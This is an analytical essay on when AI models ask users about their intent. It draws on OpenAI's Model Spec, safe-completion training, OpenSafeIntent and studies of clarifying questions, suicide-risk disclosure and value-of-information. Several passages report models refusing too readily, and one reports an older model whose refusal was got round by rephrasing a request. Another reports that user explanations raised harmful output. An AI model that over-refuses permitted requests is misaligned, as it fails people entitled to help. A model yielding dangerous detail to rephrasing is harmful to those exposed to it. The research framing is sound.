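OpenAI gives no reason for banning the question, but a likely reason is that it would rarely identify a bomber. A student with a geometry problem would say no, and so would most people planning a bombing. The question would also annoy the student.

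OpenAI's models must withhold the most dangerous information whatever the user's purpose. They mustn't give anyone a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even for historical research, though they can describe the drug and its dangers in general terms. So the models should first consider what the answer would contain, and then treat the user's intent as a reason to limit help only if the user has revealed it.

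OpenAI admits that this lets some people misuse the answers. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list of them, although a thief could send the same message. OpenAI classes the thief's use of the list as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the thief's account.

OpenAI's ban covers asking for a reason that the person hasn't given. But the supposed nurse in Anthropic's constitution has already volunteered a reason, so the model only has to judge how credible it is.

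The ban protects users from feeling accused, but only if the assistant helps when it is unsure. The woman who got a refusal while discussing a prayer wanted ChatGPT to ask what she meant, but under OpenAI's rules it should probably have answered without asking. If a model wrongly leans towards refusing, however, the ban stops it from asking a question that could have corrected the mistake. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so this will sometimes happen.

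Companies that build on OpenAI's models can't remove the ban, because it is one of the "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. A hospital could tell the model that everyone using its system is a clinician, but it presumably couldn't have the model question each of them about their motives and refuse those who give bad answers.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Neither description mentions a change to the rules on intent.

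### Questions that OpenAI allows

The assistant can still ask about purpose if the answer won't decide whether it refuses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number. The assistant refuses, then offers to help the user reach her through official channels if they explain why. The user can answer honestly without losing anything, because the assistant has already refused to give out the number.

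OpenAI is much more relaxed about questions that clarify the task. It wants the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should also look for the missing detail in the conversation, files or search results before asking the user. The right-hand column below includes some reasons that OpenAI doesn't state.

| Request | What the assistant should do | Likely reason |
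|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and say so | The user can easily correct the guess |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | A generic card would be little use |
| The purpose of a pill in a blurry photo | Ask for the name of the medicine | A wrong guess could be dangerous |
| Code to translate, with instructions to output only code | Translate it without asking | A question would break the developer's format |

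The assistant should try to answer and say what information would improve the answer, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear. In the painkiller example, the assistant would tell the parent whom to call before asking which painkiller it is.

The rule about task questions is only a "guideline", a rule that context alone can override. A developer can therefore make an assistant ask many more questions about the task, but can't make it ask more questions whose answers determine whom it refuses.

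### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models, so that less depends on guessing the user's intent. The older method taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a person with bad intentions could get around a refusal by rephrasing the request. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained with the older method, two requests for the same details about setting off a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

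The newer method, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a model sees a request together with OpenAI's policy on that type of content, reasons about the policy, and writes an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining answers without showing the policy, so that the model learns to apply it from memory. The model learns three kinds of reply:

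- A direct answer, if the request is harmless
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance and leaves out dangerous detail
- A refusal with a short reason and some constructive alternatives

In the second stage, the model practises answering and gets a reward for each reply:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is the reply's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a full but dangerous answer scores *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A cautious answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or serving their underlying goals, for example by offering a safer alternative.

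OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to fit. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that seemed to seek advice or instructions for doing wrong. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions for stealing a car. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

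Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. They used one pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and a second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The model with the new training was safer than its matched partner on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its mistakes were less severe, and its safe replies were more helpful.

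The matched pair is good evidence that the training itself caused the difference. But OpenAI was testing its own method, and the evaluation measured the quality of replies, not whether the people who sent the prompts felt helped or suspected. The helpfulness average also excludes unsafe replies, so it covers a different set of replies for each model.

None of the three kinds of reply is a question. The reward depends only on the request and the assistant's final response, so it can't reflect what the user would say next. A scorer who never sees the parent's answer might find "Which painkiller is it?" unhelpful. This training could therefore discourage useful questions, although the models may still learn to ask them from other parts of their training.

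Safe completion at least avoids one fault of the "partial compliance" that users rated well in the guardrail experiment, where the chatbot hid that it was leaving something out. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 says which details it won't give, then recommends professional standards and the manufacturer's data. A professional who got this reply would know what was missing and where to find it.

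OpenAI doesn't always require such openness. By default, a model mustn't mislead people by leaving out important information. But if someone asks leading questions to confirm how to make a chemical weapon, the model may say it isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and accepts it because a refusal would confirm the recipe. That is reasonable for chemical weapons, but an assistant that answered questions about tablets the same way would mislead any nurse who asked.

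### The same task with different intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* tests whether models adjust their help when the user's purpose changes. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each built around one task. Every set has harmless, malicious and ambiguous versions, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. In a set about painkillers, the harmless version might mention a toddler, the malicious one might mention a plan to make somebody ill, and the ambiguous one would just ask how many tablets are dangerous.

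In tests that don't keep the task the same, malicious prompts may also be more technical or detailed than benign ones. If a model refuses them, it's unclear whether it responded to the intent or the wording.

The researchers tested 20 models and counted a set as safe only if the model replied safely to all three versions. This is much stricter than averaging the replies. A model that replies safely to only two versions in every set is safe 67% of the time, but none of its sets count as safe. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 had more safe sets.

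They also scored usefulness from 0 to 1, giving unsafe replies zero. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 over all three versions, and the average model 0.42. No model could reach 1, because there is often no very useful way to help with a malicious request. On ambiguous requests alone, the average was 0.48. But when models answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version safely, their answers to the ambiguous one were only 0.04 less useful. Models in this test lost far more points from unsafe answers than from being too cautious.

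The most useful result for choosing a reply concerns the two kinds of middle ground:

| Reply to an ambiguous request | Share of replies | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer that stays on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Refusals made up most of the remaining 2%. Keeping an answer general didn't make it safe, since it can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. For the painkiller question, this favours explaining what to do if a child has swallowed tablets, which is also more useful to the parent, over outlining how an overdose harms the body.

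The table doesn't prove that changing the task *makes* a reply safer, because the models chose how to reply. They may have given general answers to especially risky requests, which would make general answers look worse. But the difference between 58% and 19% is large, and this selection would have to be strong to explain all of it.

Small changes of wording also changed how models behaved. When researchers sent all five versions of an ambiguous request, models answered all five safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, some answers were safe and others weren't. The nurse could therefore get a full answer one night and a cautious one the next just by phrasing the question differently. This is a serious weakness in inferring intent from a single message, because the model may be responding to a change in wording when the intent is the same.

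The researchers then took the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what type of reply would be appropriate. Some models often recommended an unrestricted answer, which means they had missed the risk. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, but hadn't followed their own recommendation. Telling a model to ask when intent is unclear would do little for the first group, because those models wouldn't detect a reason to ask.

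OpenSafeIntent has a few weaknesses as a guide to the painkiller question. AI models wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, including its own. On ambiguous requests, Claude's harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while human raters differed from one another by 0.56. The test's seven types of harm don't include self-harm, so it doesn't cover the person in crisis.

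It does cover dangerous substances, one of the two areas where models were least consistently safe. Models were also less consistent when people wanted an explanation than when they wanted a plan. The painkiller question asks for an explanation about a dangerous substance, so it has two of the features that models handled less consistently.

### Telling a model to ask

A developer can also try to change a model's responses with a system prompt, the instructions the model gets before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Some told the model to answer directly, some to refuse unsafe requests, and some to clarify. The others covered matters such as offering safe alternatives or relying on evidence.

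One of the "clarify" prompts tells the model to ask a clarifying question when unclear intent affects whether it should answer, refuse or redirect, which is almost exactly what OpenAI forbids.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model that refuses more harmful requests has got better at telling them from harmless ones or just refuses more of everything. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists use for similar problems, such as working out whether a witness can recognise a face or just tends to say yes.

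In this analysis, *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The two measures are discriminability, *d′*, and the response criterion, *c*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability is high if the model refuses many unsafe requests and few safe ones. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

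Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. Its *d′*, which measures how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, is 2, and its *c*, which measures its bias toward or against refusing, is 0. Its developer then tells it to be stricter, and it refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 50% of safe ones. Its *d′* is still about 2, but its *c* has fallen to about −1. The model catches more unsafe requests only because it now refuses all requests more readily.

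System prompts mostly changed how readily models refused. The criterion was 0.55 under "answer" prompts and 0.30 under "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse, without measurably improving their discriminability.

Discriminability was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.28 under "clarify" prompts, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). If the criterion stayed at 0.55, a model scoring 2.46 would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 3.7% of safe ones, while a model scoring 2.28 would refuse about 72% and 4.5%.

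The analysis counts only refusals, so it treats a question about an unsafe request as a failure to refuse, just as if the model had given dangerous instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that telling models to ask makes them slightly worse at recognising danger.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones has a *d′* of 2.93. If it asked a question instead of refusing in 20 of every 100 unsafe cases, it would refuse only 70% of unsafe requests, and its *d′* would fall to 2.17. The score would fall even if all 20 users revealed harmful intent in their next message and the model then refused them. The test ends after the first reply, so it measures neither what the question would have gained nor how many honest users it would have offended.

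Models asked for clarification in 47% of replies under "clarify" prompts, compared with 32% under the other kinds. But about three-quarters of the test items came from a benchmark on conflicting instructions, where a question may have nothing to do with anyone's motives. The count also includes any request for missing information, so it doesn't separate "Which painkiller is it?" from "Why do you want to know?"

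A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the first round of labelling using only the replies, without the users' requests. A person who checked 105 replies from the three most advanced models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) agreed with the final labels 69% of the time. Those three models answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, whereas the other ten answered 850. The study is therefore better evidence about older and smaller models than about the assistants most people use.

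To find out whether asking about intent helps, researchers would have to let users answer the question, with some of them lying, and then score the model's final reply.

### Signs of suicide risk

Failing to ask is most dangerous when a practical question hides a risk of suicide. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. It would be wrong for the assistant to express sympathy and suggest a hardware store, because that reply, though polite and accurate, could help the user die by suicide. OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to the danger when the context strongly suggests it, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide.

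OpenAI's preferred reply to the request for rope expresses concern for the user's safety and tells them to contact a professional or a crisis line if they feel they might harm themselves. It doesn't ask whether they are thinking about suicide, as a 988 counsellor would have to, so the user can avoid the subject. Someone who needs the rope to tie furniture to a car roof also gets a worrying message instead of the rope, though they can at least see the mistake and correct it.

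A safety question would be just as easy to correct, and it would give a person in crisis an opening to say yes. OpenAI's ban probably doesn't prevent the assistant from asking one. The ban covers questions used to decide whether to refuse, and OpenAI separately wants the assistant to explore what people are experiencing when they discuss their mental health. But if the assistant named a shop only after the user said no, the safety question would also be a test the user had to pass, and a person who wanted the rope badly enough would lie.

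The assistant can look for signs of danger in what the person said earlier instead of asking about intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company has trained ChatGPT to do this within a conversation and across separate ones. If someone wrote on Monday that they couldn't go on and asks about tablets on Thursday, ChatGPT may have a short note about Monday's conversation, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. A separate model writes these summaries, and OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

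OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Situation | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

These are sizeable improvements, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates they started from. A rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but they would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe reply.

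OpenAI's examples of a safer response are calming the situation, refusing to give harmful details and redirecting the person to something safer. ChatGPT could presumably do well on a test for such responses without asking about suicide, so the results don't show how often it explores the risk.

In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with safety summaries and replies written without them, which suggests that the summaries don't make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most users. The people most likely to notice a difference are those whom a summary describes wrongly, such as a novelist who spent Monday writing a suicidal character's diary, but their preferences would barely affect an average over everyday chats. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes.

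A silent note may also damage trust in a way that a question wouldn't, because users can't correct a note they don't know about. If ChatGPT asks the novelist "Are you thinking about suicide?", they can answer "No, it's for a book." OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether users can read the notes about them. People who use AI for emotional support rate openness about privacy as very important, and some already worry that a chatbot will keep what they tell it forever. If they discover that ChatGPT kept a record of a time they were in distress, they may say less the next time.

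If "How many of these tablets are dangerous?" is the first message a person ever sends to the assistant, it has no earlier conversation to help it tell a nurse from a person in crisis. The cautious answer gives both of them the number of a poison line, but only a safety question directly invites the person in crisis to say what is wrong.

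## Calculating when a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the assistant's response justifies the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. It is zero if the assistant would respond the same way whatever the person's intent.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. Both questions fill a gap, but if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the one about the table is probably more useful.

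Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a rule for AI agents. The agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want. *V(b)* is the expected value of the best action the agent can take with that belief. The value of a question *q* is then

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here *p(y)* is the probability that the user gives the answer *y*, and *b_y* is the agent's belief after hearing it. The agent asks only if VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*, which Dong and colleagues define as the time and effort the question requires of the user. In their tests, which included diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

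People seem to follow a rough version of the rule. In *Act or Clarify?* by Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), participants imagined situations such as a friend telling them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask a clarifying question when the instruction was ambiguous, and about 4 points more likely when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. They thought they were much less likely to reply "Why should I do that?", which wouldn't have helped them find the pot.

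In the standard theory, free information can't make a decision worse on average, because the agent can always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI assistants, but it assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows. Asking "Why do you want to know?" can also change what the assistant is able to do, because the person may close the app before getting any help. The value-of-information formula can allow for this by treating leaving as one more possible reply, after which the assistant can do nothing. The value of asking can then be negative even if the question takes no time.

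### A method that decides whether to ask

In REVOIR, a method Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, a language model handles an ambiguous request by listing several things the user might mean and scoring how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts some questions, predicts how a user with each meaning would answer, and estimates how much the answers would improve its reply. It asks only if the best question has a higher net expected value than replying at once. If the user can correct a bad reply, the method also counts the information the correction would provide.

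Becoming more certain about what someone wants is useful only if it improves the reply. In the first test, another language model played a user with an ambiguous factual question, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness when the model asked no questions, and up to 0.55 with REVOIR. A variant that tried to reduce uncertainty as much as possible asked up to nine questions per request and never scored above 0.54.

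When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every setting and scored slightly better. Asking less makes sense for films, where a user who meant the remake can just say so. It makes sense for only some painkiller answers, because the nurse can correct one that is too cautious, but a correction comes too late for one that has helped someone overdose.

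The second test involved household tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary models didn't learn to weigh questions this way just by thinking for longer. In the factual test, they asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low.

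REVOIR has no penalty for lost trust. In the factual test, a message carries no penalty up to a word limit of at least 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, so the assistant can ask "Why do you want to know?" without penalty. In the household test, every question carries a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying all of a user's preferences is worth 1. Developers can adjust the penalties, so they could add one for causing offence, but they would need to know how large to make it.

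The simulated users also answered according to their true intent and never left because of a question. In one variation, they gave a careless reply such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, and REVOIR still did well. But someone who isn't paying attention is easier to handle than someone who is insulted or lying. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

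Some researchers do include impatience in the calculation. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) gives each simulated user a limited number of patience points. A question uses up 2 and a rejected answer uses up 4. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated users who might stop answering, then tried it with 76 real people, who got closer to the picture they wanted with fewer questions. Patience in these studies depends on how many questions the assistant asks, so "Which painkiller is it?" and "Why do you want to know?" would reduce it by the same amount.

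### The painkiller question in numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on who leaves and who tells the truth. **All the numbers in it are invented.** Suppose that 1,000 people ask how many tablets are dangerous, of whom 980 are harmless and 20 are at risk of suicide. Each outcome has a value:

| Outcome | Harmless asker | At-risk asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a full answer | +1 | −50 |
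| Gets a cautious answer | +0.8 | +5 |
| Leaves without an answer | 0 | −10 |
| Discloses the risk and gets help | Doesn't apply | +10 |

If the assistant doesn't ask anything, the totals are:

- Full answers for everyone: (980 × 1) + (20 × −50) = 980 − 1,000 = **−20**
- Cautious answers for everyone: (980 × 0.8) + (20 × 5) = 784 + 100 = **884**

Now suppose the assistant asks about intent first and gives a full answer to anyone who claims a harmless purpose. In the bad case, 10% of harmless people and 30% of at-risk people leave, and half of the at-risk people who stay disclose. In the good case, only 2% and 10% leave, and 80% of the at-risk people who stay disclose. (The fractions of people are averages over many groups of 1,000.)

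| Group | Bad case | Good case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, leave | 98 × 0 = 0 | 19.6 × 0 = 0 |
| Harmless, stay | 882 × 1 = 882 | 960.4 × 1 = 960.4 |
| At risk, leave | 6 × −10 = −60 | 2 × −10 = −20 |
| At risk, disclose | 7 × 10 = 70 | 14.4 × 10 = 144 |
| At risk, claim a harmless purpose | 7 × −50 = −350 | 3.6 × −50 = −180 |
| **Total** | **542** | **904.4** |

Compared with giving everyone a cautious answer, asking first loses 342 points in the bad case and gains 20.4 in the good one. Most of the loss in the bad case comes from the seven people who hide the risk.

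The result depends heavily on how many people disclose. In the good case, 80% of the at-risk people who stay disclose, and the total is 904.4. If only that rate changes, the total falls to 796.4 at 70% and 580.4 at 50%. Asking first beats cautious answers only if more than about 78% disclose.

A disclosure rate of 80% looks optimistic compared with the rates in published studies. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 75.6% of people who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 52% of people who had had such thoughts in the past year had told someone. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, 37% to 38% of people who had experienced suicidality had withheld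 it from their clinician. These people had months or years to tell someone, so we can't use the figures to predict how many would tell an AI assistant within a minute of being asked.

The assistant in this calculation also follows a bad rule, because it believes everyone. Compared with a cautious answer, a full answer is worth 0.2 more to a harmless person and 55 less to someone at risk, so it is worth giving only if there are more than 275 harmless people for each person at risk. Even in the good case, the people who claim a harmless purpose include only about 267 harmless people for each person at risk. Giving all of them the cautious answer would raise the total from 904.4 to 910.3. All of the question's net benefit comes from people who disclose that they are at risk, and a claim like "I'm a nurse" shouldn't get someone the full answer.

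A clarifying question is unnecessary when the same threshold is already met. In a tool that only intensive-care staff can use, there may be more than 275 harmless askers for each one at risk before anyone explains why they are asking. The assistant could then answer fully without a clarifying question.

### Answers that nobody can check

Game theorists call a claim like "I'm a nurse" cheap talk, because making it takes no effort and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be useful if both sides want the same thing. Two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie about where they are going. But a poisoner and an assistant want different things, so the poisoner will say whatever a harmless person would say.

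Suppose one person in 1,000 is planning to poison someone, and all 1,000 claim a harmless purpose when asked why they want the information. The chance that any one of them is the poisoner is still 1 in 1,000, so the assistant has learned nothing. If a tenth of the harmless people leave because they feel insulted, the chance for those who remain rises to about 1 in 900. The question might catch a poisoner careless enough to tell the truth, but it would do little against one who thinks briefly before answering.

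Believing explanations can also make a model less safe. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations with 14 models, using 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. In their first replies, models gave between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. By the end of conversations in which the user explained their purpose at least once, this had risen to 37.0% to 75.2%.

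This helps honest users, but the explanations also led to more harmful content. All 14 models got higher average harm ratings in these conversations than in ones where the user only argued, rephrased the request or made small talk. Claude Haiku 4.5 crossed the researchers' threshold for harmful content in 7.9% of first replies and 12.2% of conversations with explanations. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 9.4% and 65.0%. Part of the increase is because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce harmful content. The users' explanations were true by design, but a dishonest user could have given the same ones.

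Conversations in which the user gave an explanation ended up about equally harmful whether the model first refused or helped. An assistant that refuses but relents after a convincing explanation may only delay the dangerous answer by two messages.

A person in crisis differs from a poisoner because part of them may want the number while another part wants someone to notice. They therefore share some of the assistant's goals, and a question, especially one about safety, can give them an opening to ask for help.

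Whether people answer a question openly depends partly on what they think will happen next. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal thoughts said they feared practical consequences, mainly being hospitalised against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. An assistant that can truthfully say "I can't send anyone to you" might learn more than one that only words its question kindly.

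### Answering first and asking afterwards

The assistant can get some of the benefit of asking with much less risk by giving the cautious answer first, so that anyone who leaves without replying still has an answer. It could then add, "If you tell me what's happened, I can be more specific. If you're thinking about hurting yourself, you can tell me that too."

With the same invented numbers, the total starts at 884, and each at-risk person who discloses adds 5, because getting help is worth 10 and they already have a cautious answer worth 5. If 6 of the 20 disclose, the total is 914. That is higher than the total from asking first, even in the good case with the better rule, when 14.4 people disclosed. If nobody replies, the total stays at 884, whereas asking first could lower it to 542.

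Many people may never reply, which is the weakness of this approach. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect chatbot use, only 23.1% of visitors asked a second question. If 23.1% of the 20 at-risk people wrote again and half of those disclosed, the total would rise by about 12, to 896. This estimate is rough because asking another question is different from accepting an invitation to talk about oneself.

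How the assistant presents its questions could make a big difference to whether people answer them. In the first study in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 8 of 10 people preferred a health assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering. But when another version answered immediately and then asked, 9 of 10 still replied to at least one question. In the next study, the answers could be long, with questions sometimes in the middle, and only 1 of 10 people answered the questions directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. People began replying again after the researchers put the questions in a consistent place, separate from the answer in some versions.

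Those were only task questions, but the results suggest that the assistant should keep the cautious answer short and put the invitation at the end, where a frightened person will see it.

The invitation also mustn't become a test that people can pass by lying. If the assistant gives the lethal dose to anyone who says in their second message that they are a nurse, each at-risk person who makes that claim loses 55 points, which cancels out the gains of 275 harmless people. The assistant can still use the nurse's reply to decide what else to offer, such as an explanation of how hospitals treat an overdose.

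### What the totals leave out

The calculation gives 10 points when someone discloses and gets help, even if a relative later reads the conversation. Losing privacy can make disclosure less valuable and less likely. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research, describes focus groups in which young people said that losing privacy and being labelled a "risk" were barriers to disclosing suicidal thoughts.

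In the bad case, the total is also 542 regardless of which 98 harmless people leave. Suppose that people from a group that often faces suspicion make up 98 of the 980 harmless askers but 49 of the 98 who leave. Half of that group would get no answer, compared with about 6% of everyone else. People who are used to being followed around shops may be quicker to hear an accusation in "Why do you want to know?", and they may often be right.

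Asking people to explain themselves also encourages them to say who they are, and models may not treat everyone's answer equally. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models passages to complete about race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the instructions were in African American English but didn't mention race, refusals fell almost to zero, though the replies were also less sanitised. The study used writing tasks rather than questions about overdoses, but it shows that a personal detail can change a model's reply to the same task.

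Black and Hispanic people in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey were also less likely than White people to have told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. If they are as reluctant to tell an assistant as they are to tell other people, a policy that depends on people disclosing these thoughts will help them less.

Finally, the calculation covers only one conversation. Suppose that half of the 19.6 harmless people who leave in the good case never come back, and that each of them misses ten later answers worth 0.8 points each. The total then falls by 78.4 points, from 904.4 to 826, which is worse than giving everyone a cautious answer. But the calculation also leaves out a possible benefit, since someone who disclosed and got real help may come back sooner the next time they are in danger.
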